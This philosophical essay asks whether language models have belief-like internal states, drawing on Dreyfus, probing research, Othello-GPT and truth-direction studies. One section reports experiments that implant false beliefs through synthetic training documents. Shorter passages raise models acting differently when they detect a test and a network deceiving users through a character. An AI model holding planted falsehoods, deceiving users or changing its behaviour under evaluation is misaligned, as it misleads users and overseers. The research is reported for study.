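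Putnam also considered the possibility that there is no general method to find. Evolution may have given us a huge number of separate tricks, which AI researchers would then have to discover one at a time. This resembles Dreyfus's suggestion that everyday physics has no theory, but Putnam didn't think either outcome was certain. In another passage that Lokhorst quotes, he advised people to "wait until AI achieves something and then have an issue".

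In the same issue, Dennett described AI as "in large measure, philosophy", since it deals with the questions of what reasoning is and how people make decisions. He thought that some philosophers had dismissed the field after a quick look. His point is fair even if Putnam was right about the results up to 1988. Philosophers had been discussing induction for centuries, but anyone who tries to program a machine to learn has to face problems like the one about Emerson Hall straight away.

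### Networks that learn without rules

Some machines have never worked from lists of facts and rules. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns into classes by adjusting the strengths of its connections. He thought it would be easier to build a system that could learn intelligent behaviour than to write down what such behaviour is. Research on neural networks nearly stopped around 1970, partly because of a critical book by Minsky and Seymour Papert, and revived in the 1980s.

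The Dreyfus brothers welcomed the revival. One of their examples is a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships. Nobody programmed it to use features such as generation or nationality. After training, a few of its internal units responded roughly to these features, but most units had no clear meaning. When training began from some other random connection strengths, the network seemed to learn the relationships without obviously using these everyday features.

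We could always describe a unit by the set of inputs that activates it and invent a name for that set. But teaching the network one more relationship might change some of the sets, so Dreyfus and Dreyfus deny that the invented features would amount to a theory of families. They conclude that a system may be able to behave intelligently in some part of life without having a theory of it.

A critic might answer that a neural network on a computer does follow formal rules, namely those for adding and multiplying its connection strengths. Dreyfus's reply to the argument from physics also applies here. He was attacking the idea that intelligence requires rules about the things we deal with in everyday life, such as aunts and grandfathers, and the network's rules describe only its units.

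So neural networks count against one version of the computational theory and in favour of another. McClamrock distinguishes two ways a machine could match a person. It could process representations by the same steps, or it could copy the way her neurons affect one another. He considers the first more interesting because cognitive scientists hope to describe those steps. If networks can be intelligent without processing representations by steps we could state, computation may be enough for intelligence even though cognitive science, as McClamrock understood it, was looking for the wrong kind of computation. But a network could also learn to store something like beliefs without anyone having planned it, and we can't tell whether it has done so just from the fact that it learned from examples.

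The Dreyfus brothers were not confident that networks would succeed. A network must apply what it has learned to new cases, and there is always more than one way to do this. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16, if each number is double the last, or 14, if we add 2, then 4, then 6. Most people share a sense of which answer is natural. Designers can build a network so that it considers only some kinds of generalisation, but it then relies on the designers' common sense, which may fail in a situation they didn't foresee. The brothers suspected that a network would share our sense of what is reasonable only if it also shared our needs and emotions, and had a humanlike body that could be injured.

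By 2007 several researchers had tried to build machines on Heidegger's principles, or on similar ones. Rodney Brooks's robots checked their sensors instead of keeping an internal description of a room that would need updating. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which characters kick blocks of ice at one another. It represented a block by its current role in the game, not as a particular object. Dreyfus thought both approaches were real improvements but avoided the problem of relevance. The designers had decided in advance which features could matter, and neither the robots nor Pengi learned to respond to anything new.

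He had more hope for Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain responds to smells. A smell pushes the activity of many neurons into one of several stable patterns, which have been shaped by past successes and failures. The smell of a carrot already affects a hungry rabbit as something to eat, without the brain first looking up what carrots smell like and then working out whether they are relevant. Similarly, after someone has lived in a city for years, the streets look familiar and she sees where to turn without consulting a stored map. Dreyfus took this idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

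Even so, Dreyfus thought a program based on Freeman's model would not find the same things significant as we do unless it also included a detailed model of a human body, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He was sure nobody would ever build one.

### What Dreyfus predicted and what he claimed

Dreyfus was right about the symbolic programs of his day. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky expected AI to be solved within a generation. By 1982 Minsky was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Early on, in a passage in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert argued that Dreyfus's philosophical sources, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, would be relevant only if computers had to conform to crude behaviourist models. But Minsky's frames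 were not crude behaviourist models, and they failed at common sense as Dreyfus had said they would.

His later prediction, that a machine would need something very like a human body to develop a human sense of what matters, has held up much worse. Current language models don't have bodies like ours, and nobody gave them a list of everything that could matter. Yet if we describe the exam and the drilling to one and ask whether to open the windows, it will usually give a sensible answer. It can also explain why a horse's allergy might matter in a race beside a field of goldenrod. Some models can operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen, which requires working out which buttons are relevant to the task.

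A defender of Dreyfus could point out that people with bodies wrote the text from which these models learned. The models may have picked up our sense of relevance from what those people bothered to mention. This is plausible. It would explain why Dreyfus's prediction failed, and human bodies would still be important. But a defender who argues this concedes that a system can acquire this sense from people without having a body itself.

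A good test of bodily skill is whether a robot can cope in a room that nobody has prepared for it. Conversation and work at a screen are poor tests, because a model that can explain how to free a stuck window may be unable to free one. A robot that passed would have a body, so its success would be evidence against Dreyfus only to the extent that its body and needs were unlike ours.

Dreyfus also made a claim about what understanding consists in, and performance is much weaker evidence about that claim. He held that things matter to us because we have needs and can be hurt. The teacher opens the window because she is uncomfortable, while a language model that gives the right advice has no stake in how warm the room is. Even if its advice were always right, that would not show that the window mattered to it. As Block's machine illustrates, we cannot tell from good answers alone what kind of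 process produced them.

But if no behaviour could count against Dreyfus's claim, he needs another reason for it, and his main one was that people know from experience what it is like for something to matter. Such experience may be necessary for understanding in a demanding sense, but it is less convincing as a requirement for belief. Ava can believe that a museum in a distant city is closed on Mondays without caring about it. People born unable to feel pain still learn what a burn is and why others pull their hands away from a stove. Dreyfus could answer that these people have plenty of other needs, and that Ava cares about many things even if not about that museum. To show that a machine with no needs could not have beliefs, he would have to explain why caring about some things is necessary for having beliefs about the rest.

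## Do language models have states that function as beliefs?

It is hard to test whether anything matters to a language model. It is easier to test the narrower claim that the model has internal states which track how things are and guide what it writes, much as beliefs guide what people say and do. A language model is also easier to examine than a brain, because researchers can read and change any number inside it.

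### Reading the numbers and changing them

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and updates the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then adjusts each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. For the text "The museum is closed on", it might assign a high probability to "Monday" and almost none to "banana". To write a sentence, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

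A language model's weights normally stay the same between conversations. Its activations are the vectors it computes as it processes a particular text.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some feature of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by its own fixed weight, adds up the results and classifies the noun as plural if the total is high enough. Researchers train the probe on sentences for which they know the answer and test it on new ones. Its only input is the activations, so if it does well on the new sentences, the activations carry the information.

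The model might still not use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how an intervention can test this. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Researchers can edit the part of the activations that the probe reads as plural so that the probe reads it as singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely, the model was using that part to choose the word.

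### A model that learned Othello

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap, so one move can change the colour of several squares. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a description of the board. It could not have memorised every possible game, and it did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

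The researchers trained probes to work out from the model's activations whether each square on the Othello board was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board. This accuracy alone did not show that the model represented the board, because the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from that list. So the researchers edited the activations to change the colour that a probe read for a square. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

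Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simpler probes could read the board if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", so a probe's success can depend on whether researchers guess which concepts the model uses. Other researchers reported in 2024 that Othello-GPT relies on many narrow rules, some of which conflict, rather than a few general ones. Millière and Buckner see no evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to play out several moves in advance.

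Even so, Othello-GPT has states that carry information about the board and help to produce its moves. Millière and Buckner also describe a test for whether such a state can be wrong. Suppose a model makes a mistake, and a probe shows that it has represented one feature incorrectly. If researchers correct that feature in the activations and the mistake disappears, the false representation probably caused it. The test still depends on a theory of content, because researchers must assume that the state's function is to track that feature.

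### Looking for truth

Othello-GPT's states concern a single game, but people have beliefs about many subjects. Researchers have therefore looked for a general feature that separates the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find one without telling the probe which statements were true. They paired each statement with its negation. If the probe gave the statement a probability of p and its negation a probability of q, training penalised it by:

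(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as a coherent believer's would. The second penalises giving everything a probability of one half. This penalty is 0.01 if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, but 0.25 if both are 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 per cent more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that many features other than truth are coherent in this sense. A probe that detected what is true in some imaginary world would do just as well, and so might one that detected what most Westerners believe.

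In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for probes trained on statements labelled true or false. But their data included no negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would score. Training the probes on other negated statements did not solve the problem.

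Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used more varied statements in 2023. For one kind of probe, they subtracted a model's average activations for false statements from its average activations for true ones, and treated the difference as a possible "direction" of truth. They could make a model treat a true statement as false, or a false one as true, by shifting its activations along this direction. This suggests that the model used the direction. But they also found cases where affirmative and negative statements about cities seemed to have different directions.

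*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a later proposal by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that models use two directions. True statements are always on the same side of the general direction, but true and false statements swap sides on the "polarity-sensitive" direction when they contain a negation. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this swap could mislead a probe.

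| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Italy | no | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy | yes | +1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | +2 |

A probe trained only on the affirmative statements could learn to add the two numbers and classify a statement as true if the total is positive. It would classify the affirmative statements correctly, with totals of +3 and −3, but get both negated statements wrong, with totals of −1 and +1. A probe trained on all four statements could learn to ignore the last column.

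Better data can solve the negation problem, but it can't separate truth from every property that usually accompanies it. Researchers have to train probes on statements that nobody seriously disputes. Most of these are also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe might be detecting popularity rather than truth. The difference would matter most for disputed questions, such as whether string theory is correct, where a probe could otherwise tell us something new about what the model believes.

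### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answer, the state should usually match the truth. Otherwise true beliefs can't explain the model's success.
- Coherence: the state should give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and the same verdict on two ways of saying the same thing. It should also work for combinations such as "A and B".
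- Uniformity: one method of reading the state should work across different subjects, such as cities, plants and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it decides what to write, in the way that a believer relies on a belief.

They illustrate use with a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. Suppose researchers edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the edited state. But use is generally hard to test because nobody knows a model's overall method for choosing its words. For example, true beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would write very different things.

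Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth differently for each subject and would still have beliefs in some sense, though researchers would find them hard to read.

Accuracy is a more controversial requirement, because a believer with misleading evidence can be reasonable but mostly wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test. Their accuracy standard therefore suits models trained on ordinary text better than models trained on deliberate falsehoods.

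### Implanting false beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a language model believe false things. They chose 24 claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. (It actually follows an inverse square law.) They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

- prompting, which put a persuasive case for the claim in the model's instructions
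- direct editing, which changed the weights associated with particular facts
- document training, which used 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

The first tests checked whether the model applied the claim without a reminder. If it believed that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, it should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting and document training did well on such tests, except with the most implausible claims, but direct editing did badly.

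The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false, and asked it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Extra time to reason made little difference. For example, Qwen3-32B, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

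Slocum and colleagues count resistance to pressure as a sign of deep belief, but too much resistance could be evidence against belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's view that someone believes something only if they are able to give it up in response to strong evidence against it. They reply that language models can meet this condition because they learn from what they read during a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed. The baking example suggests that a model may have this ability in general and still not give up a particular claim.

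*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put each false claim in the model's instructions and also trained the model on documents that assumed the claim was true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but did not last when the model was challenged over several turns.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The most implausible claims were again the exception.

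In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and used probes to search for any single direction that separated truth from falsehood. The probes could identify most of the false claims, but they failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a false claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may rely on a quirk of the training documents. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

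Herrmann and Levinstein's standards can be applied to a model that was trained to believe the inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find errors in a passage that stated it.

The general-knowledge probe does well on accuracy because it also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements, which is some evidence of uniformity too. The model's physics answers show that some state in the network encodes the inverse cube law and affects what the model writes. To show that the probe reads this state, researchers would need to edit the state the probe reads and see whether the physics answers changed. Coherence is the clearest failure, because the model relies on the law in one task and rejects it in another.

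### Comparing models with the belief axioms

This incoherence conflicts with axiom D, under which nobody believes both a claim and its negation. People can have conflicting beliefs too, and some philosophers think a person's beliefs are divided into fragments that are active in different situations. On that view, the language model might believe the inverse cube law when it solves problems and disbelieve it when it checks texts for errors. The possible-worlds model could represent each fragment with its own set of worlds, but someone would have to specify which set applies in which situations.

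Axiom K requires believers to draw conclusions from what they believe. Language models sometimes do this in a way that researchers can trace. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two stored facts to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its activations represented Texas before it answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

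In other cases, models fail to draw easy conclusions. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Someone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can immediately infer that Tom Cruise is her son. Konolige's model of stored sentences and incomplete rules fits this failure better than Hintikka's, though its rules would have to depend on how a question is worded.

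Axioms 4 and 5 concern beliefs about one's own beliefs, for which there is less evidence. We could ask a model whether it believes something and compare its answer with its other behaviour. But Friedman and Duede warn that models' reports about themselves are often misleading, so a correct answer to "Do you believe this?" might only repeat what people usually say.

Degrees of belief are difficult to measure too. Millière and Buckner describe objections that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raised in 2025 to three common methods. When a model is asked how confident it is, its answer depends partly on random sampling. When it is asked the same question many times, the results depend on how much randomness the user allows. The probability a model gives the next word is the chance that the word will appear, not that a claim is true. For instance, a model might be sure that a museum closes on Mondays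 and still divide its probability between "Monday" and "Mondays".

Experiments with simpler data avoid some of these problems. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences of symbols from a process with hidden states, such as a machine whose output depends on settings an observer can't see. An ideal observer would give each possible setting a probability and revise it after every symbol. They found these probabilities in the models' activations. This result is close to a version of Hintikka's model in which worlds have probabilities, although the hidden states of an artificial process are a very narrow subject for belief.

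### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, because they think the models meet five conditions from theories of content. A representation should carry information, affect behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, have a structure that matches what it represents, and owe its function to some process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence that language models' internal states match the structure of the world from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who read the positions of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. The positions formed a recognisable map of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that training selects weights that reduce prediction errors, much as evolution selects traits that help organisms reproduce. They admit that some of their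 conditions also apply to a robot vacuum cleaner, but think that language models meet them to a greater degree.

A map can represent a city without believing anything, so whether language models have stable dispositions to act is a separate question from whether they represent the world. One study used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously been the player who received them. Coding agents are stronger evidence of such dispositions, because they break a task into steps, write and test software, and change their plan when it fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by saying that the agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain file contains the error.

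Goldstein and Levinstein still find the evidence inconclusive. Employees often pursue goals that someone else has set, and a person with severe amnesia can still have beliefs. So it doesn't seem decisive against an agent having beliefs that users choose its goals, or that many agents start each session without memory of the last. Instability is a more serious problem, because if a small change of wording alters a model's actions, one goal and one set of beliefs can't explain those actions.

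### Should researchers start inside or outside?

David Chalmers thinks researchers should try to read beliefs and other attitudes from a system's internal states. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), he proposed "thought logging", which would record an AI system's attitudes over time. The log would have to show, for example, whether the system believed that a museum was closed, wanted it to be or was only considering the possibility. Finding the concepts "museum" and "closed" in its activations would not be enough. Millière and Buckner explain that Chalmers is looking for "generalized" attitudes, which need not share every feature of human ones. His programme can therefore go ahead before anyone settles whether language models have minds like ours.

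Researchers have started to build tools that could help, such as the "activation oracles" that Goldstein and Levinstein mention. These are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

Friedman and Duede doubt that we should start by looking inside the model. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, be reasonably coherent and apply to many subjects, so an accepted claim could meet much the same standards as a believed one. To tell the two apart, we have to see what happens when the situation changes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay roughly the same from one context to another, whereas what a person accepts can depend on what is at stake.

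They compare this with research on fish that find objects by producing weak electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. Watching the fish hunt revealed that signals from prey affect only a small area, and when researchers used such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Observing a language model in many kinds of conversation is the equivalent of watching the fish hunt. Researchers can vary the model's training and instructions, the user's requests, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

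The experiments on implanted facts partly support Friedman and Duede. Prompting and document training gave similar results on the general-knowledge probe, and the difference appeared only under pressure in conversation. A natural description is that the prompted models had accepted the claim for the conversation without believing it.

But behaviour cannot always settle whether a model believes something. A model might behave differently when it detects a test, and McGregor and colleagues proved that many combinations of beliefs and goals can fit the same behaviour. The stricter probes in Slocum and colleagues' study distinguished many false claims from true ones, including the kinds of claims that document-trained models usually defended under pressure. Conversation had not revealed this difference, though it may only reflect the style of the training documents. Behaviour is the better guide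 to what we should count as a belief, but internal evidence can help us choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

### Who is the believer?

All these tests assume that we know whose beliefs we are testing. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that the museum is open on Mondays and another that it is closed that day. Whether the chatbot has contradicted itself depends on what we count as the chatbot.

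The believer could be the network, whose weights are the same in both conversations. These weights might store beliefs that the network isn't currently using, much as Ava, when asleep, still believes that Venus is bright. If so, the two answers are evidence that either the network's beliefs are inconsistent or at least one answer doesn't express what the network believes.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might instead produce a separate agent. An agent that is playing chess can want to win and have no interest in the poem that another agent is writing for someone else. On this view, the two answers about the museum are a disagreement between two agents, and neither agent has contradicted itself. In another 2025 paper, Chalmers also favours something tied to a single conversation over the network or the computer that runs it. One reason to reject the computer is that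 it can handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move between computers.

Shanahan and colleagues' idea of role-play suggests a third candidate, the character. A chatbot that plays a flat-earther produces sentences that express the character's beliefs, as an actor does. Characters may not have real beliefs, since Hamlet believes things only in the play. But unlike Hamlet's, the "beliefs" of the helpful assistant that most users talk to can affect real software, purchases and emails.

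*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) also discusses agents with written memories. They live in a simulated town and record what they observe as sentences in a file. A language model selects relevant memories and uses them to plan the next day. One agent, which started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in an agent's memory are the best candidates for its beliefs. If engineers replaced the language model but kept the file, the agent might keep many of its beliefs.

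| Possible believer | What the two answers about the museum would show | Where to look for its belief |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Inconsistent beliefs, or an answer it doesn't believe | The weights, and behaviour across many conversations |
| One conversation | Two agents disagree | Activations and behaviour in that conversation |
| The character | Inconsistency only if the same character gave both answers | What that character says and does |
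| An agent with a memory file | Inconsistency if it used the same file both times | The file, and how the agent uses it |

The choice also affects what counts as a lie. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model with stable beliefs and a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might still give unstable answers, telling different users different things without believing all of them. This is possible, but it could explain away almost any inconsistency. Researchers would need separate evidence of the model's beliefs and goal to make the explanation convincing.

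To lie, a speaker must say something she believes is false, usually to deceive someone. If a probe's output is "false" when the assistant says that the museum is open, this is good evidence of a lie only if the probed state belongs to the same believer that made the statement. If the network represents the museum as closed while the assistant character represents it as open, the network might be deceiving the user through a character that is sincerely mistaken.

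For most purposes, a single conversation seems a better candidate for the holder of beliefs than the network, because the stored weights do nothing until they are run on some text, and the system can use information to act only within a conversation. But one conversation can contain several characters. If a user asks for a dialogue between an astronomer and a flat-earther, the model will write lines that contradict each other. A probe might classify the flat-earther's lines as false even though nobody is lying.
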